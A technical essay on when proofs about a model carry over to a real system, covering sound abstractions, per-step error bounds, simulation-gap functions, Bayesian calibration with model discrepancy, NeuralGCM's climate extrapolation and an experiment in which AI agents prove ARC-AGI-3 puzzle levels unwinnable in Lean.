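Only results that hold for every run of the model carry over to the real vehicle. With a gap of 16 m, the model contains a run in which the brake delivers 4 m/s² throughout and the vehicle hits the obstacle, even if the real brake never delivers less than 5 m/s². A failed proof therefore does not show that the real vehicle is unsafe. Similarly, a run that reaches the loading bay in the model does not show that the real vehicle can get there, since the real vehicle may be unable to follow that run. To show that something is possible, an engineer needs a model that allows only what the real system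 can certainly do.

Under strict conditions, an algorithm can learn both the cautious and the permissive model from recordings. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) study models that list the facts that must hold before each action and the facts the action changes. Suppose a forklift's "lift" action succeeds once with the battery charged, the forks lowered and the warning lamp on. It succeeds again with the lamp off, so the lamp doesn't matter. Then it fails with the battery charged, the lamp on and the forks raised, so lowered forks are necessary. Nobody has tried it with a flat battery, so the cautious model requires a charged battery and lowered forks, while the permissive model requires only lowered forks.

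Any plan that works in the cautious model works in reality. If the permissive model has no plan for reaching a state, none exists in reality either. The permissive model is therefore the sound abstraction, although Aineto and Scala call it "complete" and use "sound" for the cautious one. The permissive model keeps every effect that the recordings have not ruled out, so a single action may have several outcomes.

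These guarantees assume that the learner sees the whole state, that the recordings contain no mistakes, and that the true rule is a plain list of required facts. The algorithm detects that one of these assumptions has failed only when the recordings contradict every candidate rule. For example, if lifting also works with raised forks when the pallet stands on a ramp, the permissive model wrongly forbids such lifts, and nothing reveals the mistake until somebody tries one.

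### People and other unpredictable parts

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest using a nondeterministic model instead, which defines a set of actions a person might take without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then checks whether the specification holds for every action in the set.

Suppose a worker near the vehicle may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s and change course at any moment. A vehicle braking from 10 m/s at 4 m/s² or more takes at most 3 s to stop, including the half-second delay. In that time it covers at most 17.5 m and the worker comes at most 6 m closer. If the vehicle reacts when the worker is 23.5 m away, it will be at rest before they touch. The proof doesn't depend on where the worker is going or whether the worker has seen the vehicle.

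In exchange, the conclusion is weaker. An engineer can no longer prove that the vehicle and the worker never touch, because the worker may walk into a parked vehicle, but only that the vehicle is not moving if they do. Looser limits on people's movement in the model also increase the required distance. If a worker may run at 8 m/s, it rises to 41.5 m. If a worker may step out from behind a shelf one metre ahead, the vehicle has to travel at less than 1.5 m/s, even if the worker then stands still.

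This tradeoff may be acceptable for a warehouse. It seems much less attractive for an AI system that advises millions of people or trades in a market, because a set wide enough to cover everything those people might do would include almost every outcome, and few interesting specifications would hold in all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for conservative overapproximation only "if feasible".

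### Adding up small errors

Many useful models are nearly right without being sound abstractions. If each prediction is off by a little, we can calculate how much of a proof about the model still holds in the environment.

Total variation measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of outcomes, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose that in every state, for the action the policy takes there, the model's distribution over next states and the environment's differ by at most ε in total variation. Let p(k, s) be the probability that the real system fails within k steps of state s, and let q(k, s) be the model's figure for the same thing. The claim is that

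p(k, s) ≤ q(k, s) + kε.

For k = 0 the two sides are equal, because the system has either failed already or not. For k + 1 steps from a state that has not yet failed, average over the next state s′:

p(k + 1, s) = E_env[p(k, s′)] ≤ E_env[q(k, s′)] + kε ≤ E_model[q(k, s′)] + ε + kε = q(k + 1, s) + (k + 1)ε.

By the claim for k steps, replacing p with q inside the average lowers it by at most kε. Replacing the environment's distribution with the model's lowers it by at most another ε, because q lies between 0 and 1. So over H steps, the real failure probability is at most the model's failure probability plus Hε.

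Take a policy with a proved failure probability of 10⁻⁶ in the model, a per-step error of ε = 10⁻⁵, and a task of H = 1,000 steps. The bound is

10⁻⁶ + 1,000 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻².

The proof bounds failures at one in a million runs, but the engineers can claim a bound of only one in a hundred. Model error contributes ten thousand times as much to that second bound as the failures the proof allows, so reducing the proof's failure probability to zero would change almost nothing. To claim two in a million, the engineers would need to reduce ε to 10⁻⁹, and confirming an error that small would take an enormous number of trials.

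The bound is also not needlessly pessimistic. In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) compare Markov chains, systems whose next state depends only on the present one and on chance. They prove that a per-step error of ε changes the probability of any property of a k-step run by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, and that some pairs of systems differ by exactly this amount, which is never more than kε. In the example above, this lowers the bound from 0.01 to 0.00995.

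They also restate the bound as a guessing game. An observer sees one recording and has to decide whether it came from the model or the environment, which are equally likely. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 steps, even an ideal observer is right at most 50.5% of the time. Failures can therefore still occur in one run out of a hundred, even when the model is practically indistinguishable from its environment.

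When most runs end early, *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives a tighter bound by replacing Hε with ε times the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the run is still going. For a task that may take 1,000 steps but takes 50 on average, the bound is 50ε, or 5 × 10⁻⁴.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a related formula. If a policy provably satisfies its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they conclude that the policy satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 10⁻⁵ and n = 1,000 this is 0.99005, practically the same answer. The assumptions are not quite the same, though:

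- The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound starts from a proof that the policy always succeeds in the model. The Hε bound also accepts a proof that it fails with some small probability.
- Multiplying the factors requires that the chance of an error at each step be at most ε given that no error has come before. If all one knows is that each step has an overall error probability of at most ε, the chances can simply add. Two steps with a 10% chance of error each, where the errors never occur together, fail 20% of the time and not 19%.
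- The Hε bound requires a limit on total variation in every state the policy can reach. Given that, it needs no assumption that errors at different steps are independent.

Neither formula works for a mistake that persists. If an engineer is 99% sure that the floor is dry, there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong for the whole journey. Treating this as a separate 1% risk at each of 1,000 steps would reduce the assurance from 99% to about 0.004%.

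The definition of ε can also mislead when the model and the environment have different states and somebody must first decide which ones match. Bian and Abate warn that one definition in the literature compares only the probabilities of moving into whole blocks of matched states. For any ε above zero, two systems can satisfy this definition even though one is certain to reach a given state within two steps and the other is certain not to.

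### When the environment is a program

A computer game or a simulated market has rules that a machine can execute, so it is possible in principle to compare the model with the environment in every case. Schwoebel and colleagues use one program as both the environment and the agent's model of it, so the model's dynamics contribute no error.

Checking the model against the environment on a sample of cases gives much weaker evidence. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), language models wrote the rules of a board game as code. One version matched the true game on every sampled transition but lacked a tiebreak rule. That rule decided only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. Over 4,800 games, a planner using the incomplete program scored 0.404 against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 0.495 for equal opponents.

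If a rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, a check of N independent games misses it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. For r = 0.025 and N = 100, this is 8%. More random games would catch this rule, but a competent planner may head for situations that random play almost never reaches. Aguilar Martín built a small game in which a model with a faulty way of inferring hidden information passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a competent player exposed the fault.

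### Proving that a game cannot be won

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make proofs about a learned model hold in its environment. The experiment used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player is not told the rules or the goal. An AI agent explores a game and writes its guesses about the rules as short Python programs. After each batch of actions, the system tests every guess against everything observed so far, and the agent must revise or withdraw any that fail before continuing. It then merges the guesses into a small set of objects and rules, translates these into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proves theorems about them.

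One game shows why this might be worth doing. Clicking a button rearranges coloured tiles, and the player wins when a yellow tile reaches a marked slot. The agent first wrote eleven separate descriptions of the buttons, then merged them into the single rule that every button permutes the tiles. A permutation never changes the number of tiles of each colour, so if someone recolours the only yellow tile, no sequence of clicks can win, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried.

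The main test used a game in which a block moves through a maze and casts spells that resize it, teleport it or fire a shot. Moves and panel clicks each use one unit of the budget, completing a spell uses one more, fuel restores ten, and the winning move uses none. The researchers rearranged two levels and set their budgets at 18 and 35 units. An exhaustive search of the game's own program, covering about 906,000 configurations on level 4 and 1.42 million on level 5, had shown that winning takes at least 19 and 36 units, so each budget was one unit too small.

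The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, did not know this. They had to learn the rules and prove a minimum cost. One way to do so is to find a function V of the game state w such that

V(w) ≤ cost(w, a) + V(w′) for every legal action a that leads from w to w′,

V(w) ≤ 0 for every winning state.

Summing the first inequality over the steps of any winning sequence shows that the sequence costs at least V(w₀), where w₀ is the opening state. If V(w₀) is 19, a budget of 18 is not enough to win. Like a barrier function, V covers every possible sequence without the need to list them.

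All six runs, three on each level, produced valid Lean proofs that the level could not be won within its budget. Four of the six also gave the right minimum cost.

| Level | Budget | True minimum | First proved minimum | After feedback | Does the proof hold in the game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 19 | Yes, after the repair |
| 4 | 18 | 19 | 19 | – | Yes |
| 4 | 18 | 19 | 19 | – | No |
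| 5 | 35 | 36 | 37, charging for the winning move | – | Yes |
| 5 | 35 | 36 | 36 | – | Yes |
| 5 | 35 | 36 | 47 | 37, charging for the winning move | Yes, after the repair |

(An agent that never wins cannot discover that the winning move is free, so Pan and colleagues count 37 as correct.)

For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 without this method and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the same levels with coding tools in twelve runs. In five runs, the agent claimed at some point that the level was impossible, and only one of those five gave a correct minimum. None of the twelve produced a Lean proof, but the researchers had asked only the other agents for one.

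### Valid proofs from incomplete rules

The bounds of 20 and 47 came from rules stricter than the game's. On level 4, the agent had learned that the block collects fuel by walking onto it. When a large block walks, the game checks only its top-left quarter for fuel, but when a block grows, the game checks the whole area it comes to cover. A small block can therefore collect fuel by growing over it, and the shortest route depends on this. On level 5, a piece of terrain had stopped a shot, and the agent wrongly concluded that shots have a limited range. Both models lacked moves that the game allows, so neither was a sound abstraction.

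Even so, the two agents' claims about the budgets the researchers set were true. Level 4 cannot be won with 18 units, whether the minimum is 19 or 20. The claimed minimum of 20 was false, but the error did no harm only because the researchers had set the budget below the true minimum of 19. Had they allowed 19 units, the same rules would have led to an equally valid proof that the level was impossible, even though the player could have won it.

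Lean cannot catch such mistakes. Pan and colleagues tested their checks by planting errors in three models. The checks rejected all 12 invalid certificates and flagged all six theorems that were true only because their premises could never hold, but detected none of the 18 errors in the rules of the game.

The researchers then told the two agents that a cheaper win existed, without revealing its cost, the route or the faulty rule. Each had up to four more attempts. Both went back to the game, found the faulty rule and proved a new, correct bound. GPT-6 Astra received the same hint in two runs and corrected its figure from 22 to 19 in both, without a formal proof. Claude Opus 5.5 on its own did not correct its figure in either of its two runs. Explicit rules evidently make a model easier to repair, but the hint came from people who already knew the answer, and nobody on a warehouse floor could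 give one.

### Which of the proofs held in the game

A sound abstraction has to reproduce every move in the environment. Pan and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, calling a model a sufficient cover of a task if it reproduces, step by step, every optimal winning sequence in the environment. Suppose a proof shows that a level can't be won within its budget in such a model. If the level could be won within that budget in the environment, the winning sequence that used the least of it would be optimal. The model would then contain that sequence, which contradicts the proof. So the proof also holds in the environment, even if the model gets many irrelevant moves wrong.

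The models that gave 20 and 47 were not sufficient covers, because each lacked a move on the cheapest route. The results about the budgets were still true, so being a sufficient cover is enough for transfer but not necessary. This condition is also awkward to check directly, because anyone who knows the optimal winning sequences already knows the minimum cost.

Pan and colleagues therefore checked the certificates, using the repaired versions where they existed. They used the game's program to generate every transition possible within the budget, and tested whether the inequalities or invariants in each proof held for all of them. Five of the six proofs passed. The three on level 5 needed extra work because their models omitted some real moves, such as a blocked move that turns the block on the spot. They extended those certificates to cover the missing moves, without changing the starting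 bound, and verified every inequality again.

The proof that failed had given the correct minimum of 19 from the start, even though its model of the game was wrong. The model let the block collect fuel in places where the game doesn't, and it omitted a refund elsewhere. Anyone judging the models by their conclusions would have accepted this one and rejected the one behind the bound of 20, which needed only one correction.

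The researchers' own programs, not Lean, extracted the transitions and did the comparison. The exhaustive search had settled both levels before any agent played them, so the proofs added no new knowledge about these levels. Proofs would be more valuable in a game too large to search, but this way of checking the certificates would fail there too, and someone would have to reason about the game's source code instead.

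### Using a proof to find a faulty rule

A proof has one practical use even when its premises are in doubt, because the rules it depends on are the ones worth testing. Pan and colleagues copied accurate models of the two levels, put one wrong rule into each copy, and gave Claude Opus 5.5 each faulty model with a valid proof based on it and access to the game. To succeed, Claude had to find a move in the game whose outcome contradicted the wrong rule.

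On level 4, with 50 actions allowed, it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs. It succeeded in 29 when given a list of the rules used in the proof, and in 30 when told which rule was faulty. The list also removed false alarms on models that contained no error. Random play succeeded in 12 of 42 runs on this level. An exhaustive search found all 14 of the level's planted errors, but typically needed about 137,000 actions. On level 5, even with 5,000 actions, it succeeded in 1 of 21 runs without help, 3 with the list and 5 when told the faulty rule, so knowing where to look helped little when the situation that revealed the error was hard to reach.

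### Measuring the gap between model and system

Nobody can list every transition of a physical system, so engineers have to estimate the model's error from data. Total variation is a poor measure of this error because it ignores how close a wrong prediction is. If a model predicts a speed of exactly 9.50 m/s and the vehicle is moving at 9.49 m/s, the total variation is 1, the worst possible value. It is better to measure the error as the distance between the predicted and actual speeds, which here is 0.01 m/s.

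Distances can grow from step to step. Suppose each step adds an error of at most δ and multiplies the existing error by at most L. After H steps the total is at most

δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

For L = 1, this bound is Hδ. For L = 1.1 and H = 100, it is about 138,000δ, which is too large to be useful. A controller that keeps correcting the error can bring L below 1, and then the total error never exceeds δ/(1 − L).

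In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) estimate how large the one-step error can be, in each state, between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random disturbances. They look for a function γ(x, u) that is at least as large as the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average result, for every state x and command u. A controller that copes with every error up to γ then works for the simulator's average behaviour. In effect, the inaccurate model and γ together form a sound abstraction of that average.

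The researchers tested a grid of states fine enough that every state lies within a small distance r of a tested one. For each tested state and each command, they ran the model once and the simulator 1,000 times. They then used an optimiser to fit a function that lies above all the measured differences between the two, and added two kinds of margin.

One margin covers the states between the tested ones. It relies on a Lipschitz assumption, which limits how fast a quantity can change from one state to the next. Suppose the error of the vehicle's model is measured at points along an aisle, with no place more than a metre from a test point. If the largest measured error is 0.03 m/s and the error can change by at most 0.01 m/s per metre, the error is at most 0.04 m/s anywhere in the aisle. A narrow patch of oil between two test points violates the assumption, so the bound no longer holds.

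The other margin, δ, allows for random error in the averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of n independent runs with variance at most M misses the true mean by more than δ with probability at most M/(δ²n). With M = 0.0003, δ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this bound is 0.3%. A larger margin or more runs would lower it.

Sangeerth and colleagues tried this on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The robot collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs under an earlier controller, whose gap function ignored randomness, and never collided under the new one. The data took 8.7 hours to collect. The chances of error for the robot's two position coordinates and its heading add up to 4.05%, so the stated guarantee is 95.95%.

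That guarantee depends on several things the theorem doesn't establish. Sangeerth and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants and the variance from data, and samples that miss a sharp change will make both estimates too small. The Chebyshev step bounds the chance of error for one state and command at a time, but a journey passes through many. The guarantee also concerns the average path, which can avoid an obstacle even when individual runs hit it. The 1,000 runs without a collision are encouraging on this last point, but they are test results, not part of the theorem.

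The largest assumption is that the simulator resembles a real robot. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real hardware to future work. These would be harder because the method needs tests across the whole range of states. Ghosh observes that in power grids, chemical plants and data centres, the most informative conditions are faults and operation outside normal limits, which a prudent operator refuses to create. Researchers can simulate these conditions freely, but simulators are least trustworthy there.

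### Learned abstractions with a measured error

An agent can also learn a small model together with an estimate of the model's error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes agents that build such a model as they learn to act and measure how far its transition probabilities and rewards differ from those they observe. The resulting certificate contains a property of the model and a figure for the quality of the abstraction. The agent doesn't need equations for the environment, only the ability to interact with it or simulate it.

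In the derivation of the Hε bound, each step adds only the model's error in the state the system is in. The bound therefore still holds if ε is the average error instead of the maximum, as long as the average is taken over the states the policy visits in the environment. An agent can collect those states by following the policy there.

But the figure then applies only to that policy. *Foundation World Models* gives the example of a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor, whose planner later discovers a shortcut. The model has no data on the forklifts that use the shortcut, so it predicts that the route is safe. Suppose the error is 10⁻⁵ in the corridor and 0.5 in the shortcut. The measured average is 10⁻⁵ as long as the robot never takes the shortcut, but two steps along it make the bound useless. The paper concedes that present estimates of abstraction error are conservative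 and usually assume that the data keep the same distribution or that the agent has explored everything. It proposes updating the estimates as the agent acts and marking unfamiliar routes as uncertified.

### What deduction settles and what it leaves to observation

Each of these approaches includes a theorem that a guarantee proved for the model also holds in the environment if the two are related in a particular way. The approaches differ in how we can know that the relation holds.

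| Bridge | What a proof or complete computation settles | What rests on observation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound abstraction of a physical system | Whatever never happens in the model never happens in the system | That the model allows everything the system can do |
| Hε bound | How far errors can raise the failure probability | The value of ε |
| Exhaustive comparison with a program | Both the transfer and the match | Nothing, if the program is the whole environment |
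| Simulation-gap function | The size of the gap between tested states, given the Lipschitz constant and the variance | Both of those figures, and the simulator's likeness to reality |
| Learned abstraction | The property of the compact model and its transfer | The average error on visited states |

Only the comparison with a program is entirely deductive, and only if the program itself is what one cares about. If the program simulates a warehouse, the proof does not establish that the result holds in the real warehouse.

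For physical systems, more theory can change what has to be measured. An engineer might derive the range of decelerations from the friction between the pads and the disc instead of assuming it, as in the level-4 models of Dalrymple and colleagues, which start from physical law. The premise would then be about the friction, which varies with the batch of pads and the dampness of the floor, and somebody would still have to measure it.

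## What fitting to data shows about parameters and structure

Engineers usually estimate a brake's deceleration, b, by recording the vehicle's motion and solving the model for b. Suppose they make 20 stops from 4 m/s on a dry floor and measure each braking distance with a typical error of 0.1 m. The distances average 1.6 m, and solving v²/(2b) = 1.6 gives b = 5 m/s². Averaging 20 measurements reduces the typical error to 0.1/√20, or about 0.022 m. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that error on either side, which gives a range of 1.556 to 1.644 m for the mean braking distance and 4.87 to 5.14 m/s² for b.

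Statisticians call this calibration, which means choosing the parameter values that bring the model's output closest to the observations and stating how far off those values might be. The range from 4.87 to 5.14 is a 95% confidence interval. If the engineers repeated the experiment and the fit many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true b. But that holds only if every braking distance is v²/(2b) plus independent measurement error, with the same b throughout. The interval accounts only for measurement error. After 2,000 stops it would narrow to between 4.99 and 5.01, but the engineers would still have no evidence about stops from 10 m/s, because every stop began at 4 m/s.

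### A separate term for the structure's error

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a form of calibration that allows for a wrong structure. An observation z made under conditions x is the model's output at the best parameter values, plus a discrepancy, plus noise:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

For the vehicle, x is the speed, θ is b, and η is the braking distance v²/(2b). The term δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the error that remains at the best θ because the model's structure is wrong. Averaging repeated measurements at the same speed reduces the noise, which varies between measurements, but not the discrepancy, which stays the same.

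Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, worked out what happens when an analyst leaves δ out. Their example is a machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is a straight line, y = βx, but the real machine loses some work to friction:

y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

Physically, the parameter β is the rate at which effort becomes work when the effort is so small that friction hardly matters. Its true value is 0.65. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, fitted the straight line to observations spread evenly over three ranges of effort. The standard deviations in brackets are the uncertainty that the analysis assigns to β.

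| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, 11 observations put the estimate three standard deviations below the truth, and 91 observations put it more than six below. The estimate barely moves, but the stated uncertainty keeps shrinking around it. With unlimited data the analyst would be certain that β is 0.565. (The 0.656 in the left-hand column looks like a success, but it is luck. The noise in those 31 observations happened to cancel the bias.)

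The bias arises because the ratio of work to effort falls from 0.65 near zero to 0.54 at an effort of 4, and a single straight line averages over these ratios. The fitted value of 0.565 still predicts better than the true value of 0.65. At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work, while the fitted value predicts 2.26 and the true value predicts 2.6. O'Hagan therefore distinguishes physical parameters from tuning parameters, which have no meaning beyond making the model fit. In a model with the wrong structure, a parameter named after a physical quantity may still behave like a tuning parameter.

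O'Hagan's other example shows the same thing more clearly. An object warms in a hot medium, then cools as the medium cools. Its true initial heating rate is 10, and its temperature peaks at 12.17 at time 2.24. With 91 observations from the first unit of time, a model of the wrong shape gave a heating rate of 10.57 and predicted a peak of 19.42 at time 5. With observations up to time 4, the predicted peak improved to 11.85, but the estimated heating rate worsened to 12.77, with a standard deviation of only 0.19.

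An engineer can also check the machine's model by fitting it separately to different ranges of effort and comparing the estimates of β. With 91 observations in each range, the estimates for efforts of 0.1 to 4 and 2 to 6 differ by about three times their combined standard deviation, which should not happen if one β governs both. With 11 observations in each, the difference is smaller than the combined standard deviation, so the check would not reveal the fault.

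### Why estimating the discrepancy does not recover the parameter

An obvious repair is to put δ back and estimate it together with β. Kennedy and O'Hagan treated δ as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which neighbouring points tend to have similar values. Observations shift the estimated curve up or down near the conditions where they were made. Far from any observation, the curve returns to its average, usually zero, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

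For every β, some δ fits the data perfectly. At an effort of 4, where the machine does 2.167 units of work, β = 0.65 needs a discrepancy of −0.433 and β = 0.5 needs one of +0.167. δ can make up the difference in the same way at every other effort. Unlimited data would determine the sum of the two terms exactly, but not how much each contributes. Statisticians call such a parameter non-identifiable. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) recounts that commentators raised this problem in the published discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's paper.

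In O'Hagan's results for the machine, adding a discrepancy term makes the uncertainty about β much wider. This reflects what is unknown more accurately, but the uncertainty does not narrow with more data, and the estimate still misses 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, were however accurate and improved with more observations, while more data made no difference at an effort of 6, outside that range. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, gave this pattern a theoretical basis. They proved that, under their assumptions, the method's predictions converge on the physical response, even though it can give unreasonable parameter values.

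One solution is to redefine the parameter. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) defines the "true" value as the one that minimises the distance between model and observation. Data can identify that value, but for the machine it is 0.565 over one range of effort and 0.529 over another, so it depends on the range as much as on the machine.

The other way is to use outside knowledge about the discrepancy. Friction has no effect at zero effort and otherwise can only reduce the work done. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan built this in by requiring δ and its slope to be zero at the origin, and the slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. Their analysis recovered the true value only with realistic assumptions of this kind. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) argues that such conditions on slopes are hard to obtain in practice. Its own method also needs an assumption,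 and how close its estimate comes to 0.65 depends on the constraint the analyst chooses.

### A brake that fades

Hard braking heats the pads, and hot pads grip less. Engineers call this brake fade. A stop from 10 m/s turns more than six times as much energy into heat as a stop from 4 m/s. Suppose that below 5 m/s, where the engineers ran all their trials, b is very close to 5, but that in a stop from 10 m/s fade lowers it to 3.5 m/s². The stopping distance is then

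5 + 100/(2 × 3.5) = 19.3 m.

The engineers' proof that 17.5 m is enough covers only b from 4 to 6. That range is far wider than any interval their trials gave them, but it doesn't include the actual value of 3.5, so the vehicle can hit the obstacle even though the proof is valid. The vehicle travels 5 m before braking, which leaves 12.5 m. After that distance, v² = 100 − 2 × 3.5 × 12.5 = 12.5, so it hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s.

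A discrepancy term fitted to the slow trials would not have given a reliable warning. It would be near zero at the speeds tested and would drift back to zero above them, where its margin of error would reflect the engineers' assumptions rather than measurements of the brake. Someone who understands brakes could add that heat only lengthens stops, which would settle the sign of the discrepancy but not its size.

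A few stops from 10 m/s would determine the size. Suppose half the trials start at 4 m/s and half at 10 m/s, and the engineers fit a single b to all of them by least squares. This usual method minimises the sum of the squared errors in distance. The long stops dominate that sum, so the fit gives a b of about 3.5, which predicts a braking distance of 2.3 m from 4 m/s. The vehicle actually stops in 1.6 m. Measurement error of 0.1 m cannot explain an error of 0.7 m that recurs in every slow trial, so the engineers would know that the formula needs a b that changes with speed. They would learn nothing about a heavier load or the tenth hard stop in five minutes unless some trials included those conditions.

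### Physical equations inside a weather model

Built-in structure should help most outside the range of the data, because an equation that is true at every temperature doesn't need fitting at each one. Atmospheric models are a test of this. Forecasters compare the models' predictions with the weather every day, and climate scientists want to use the same models for a warmer world that nobody has observed.

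*Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024) describes NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google. Its physical core solves the equations for the large-scale movement of air and heat under gravity and the Earth's rotation. Clouds, rain and radiation involve processes too small for the core's grid, so a neural network predicts their effect, one vertical column of air at a time. During training, the researchers ran the core and the network together on forecasts of up to five days, and adjusted the network's weights to bring the forecasts closer to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations.

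An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, and their spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. In forecasts for 2020, a year outside the training data, NeuralGCM's ensemble version had lower errors than the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' ensemble on almost all variables and lead times. Its spread was about the same size as its error, as it should be.

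NeuralGCM's physical core seems to have helped. The model kept the balance of forces behind mid-latitude winds more accurately than GraphCast, which is purely learned. When the researchers trained both models on data up to 2017 and tested them on the next five years, GraphCast's errors tended to grow as forecasts started further from the training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. The physics didn't guarantee stability, though. Of 37 simulations meant to run for two years, 35 finished and two became numerically unstable.

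The network also had an identifiability problem. It predicted only the net change of water in a column, so it could not distinguish precipitation from evaporation, since adding the same amount to both would not change the fit. A second kind of measurement can separate such quantities. Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026), in *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, trained a version directly on satellite observations of precipitation. It simulated precipitation substantially better than existing climate models and produced better medium-range precipitation forecasts than the European ensemble.

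### The same model in a warmer climate

Kochkov and colleagues tested their model by raising the sea surface temperature everywhere by the same amount, and state that it "does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates". According to *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026), the model in these tests reproduced several well-established features with 1 or 2 degrees of warming, but diverged from the predictions of physics-based models with 4 degrees.

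Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the newer version trained on satellite precipitation. They ran 20 one-year simulations at each of four levels of warming, from 1 to 4 degrees, and three 36-year simulations at both 2 and 4 degrees. They count 3 and 4 degrees as outside the training conditions because sea surface temperature in most places rarely varies by more than 2 degrees from year to year. This time, global average temperature and precipitation and the main wind patterns of the lower atmosphere responded much as they do in physics-based models. The warming high in the atmosphere and the circulation of the stratosphere still differed.

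The improvement is real but hard to attribute, because the model version, the training data and the number of runs all changed. The test is also weaker than in forecasting, because no observations exist for the climate in the 4-degree runs. Chen and colleagues instead compared those runs with seven physics-based models, which have discrepancies of their own.

Part of the success probably comes from dividing the work between the core and the network. The core's equations hold in any climate. The network's rules aren't guaranteed to, but a column of air over a warmer France may resemble one over Spain today, which was in the training data. The hottest tropical columns of a warmer world have no counterpart in that data. Even for the present climate, *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) found that a 40-year NeuralGCM simulation matched the overall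 distribution of temperatures in its study region but made the hot extremes slightly too cold.

Some effects are missing from the model's structure. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) notes that the NeuralGCM it tested has no input for greenhouse gases or aerosols and takes the sea temperature as given. The warming experiments therefore measure how the air responds to a warmer sea, not how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Other effects may be too faint for training to pick up. The preprint *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) acknowledges that fitting short forecasts will probably not teach the network processes such as cloud feedback, which barely affect next week's weather but matter greatly over decades.

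### Valid directions from an incoherent map

A purely learned model has no physical core, and its accuracy can mislead people about what it has learned. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. The street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the transformers received only each route's start, destination and list of compass directions.

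By ordinary measures, the models had learned the city's layout. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the routes from a transformer trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. The researchers could usually identify the current intersection from that transformer's internal activity.

Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. Two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, can be continued in the same ways, so a model with a coherent map should treat them alike. The shortest-path transformer scored 0.10 on this test, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also reconstructed a map from the routes of a transformer trained on random walks through the city, and found streets with physically impossible orientations that would need flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as that transformer's,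 the reconstructed map was far closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the incoherence.

A toy example shows how the usual test can miss this. In a stacking game with seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, a player may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The shortest-path transformer's incoherent map caused failures when routes included detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The transformer trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns were replaced. Its map was also incoherent, but its training data covered many places that efficient routes never pass through.

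### Orbits without gravity

In a follow-up on physics, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planetary positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The same law applies to problems unrelated to orbits.

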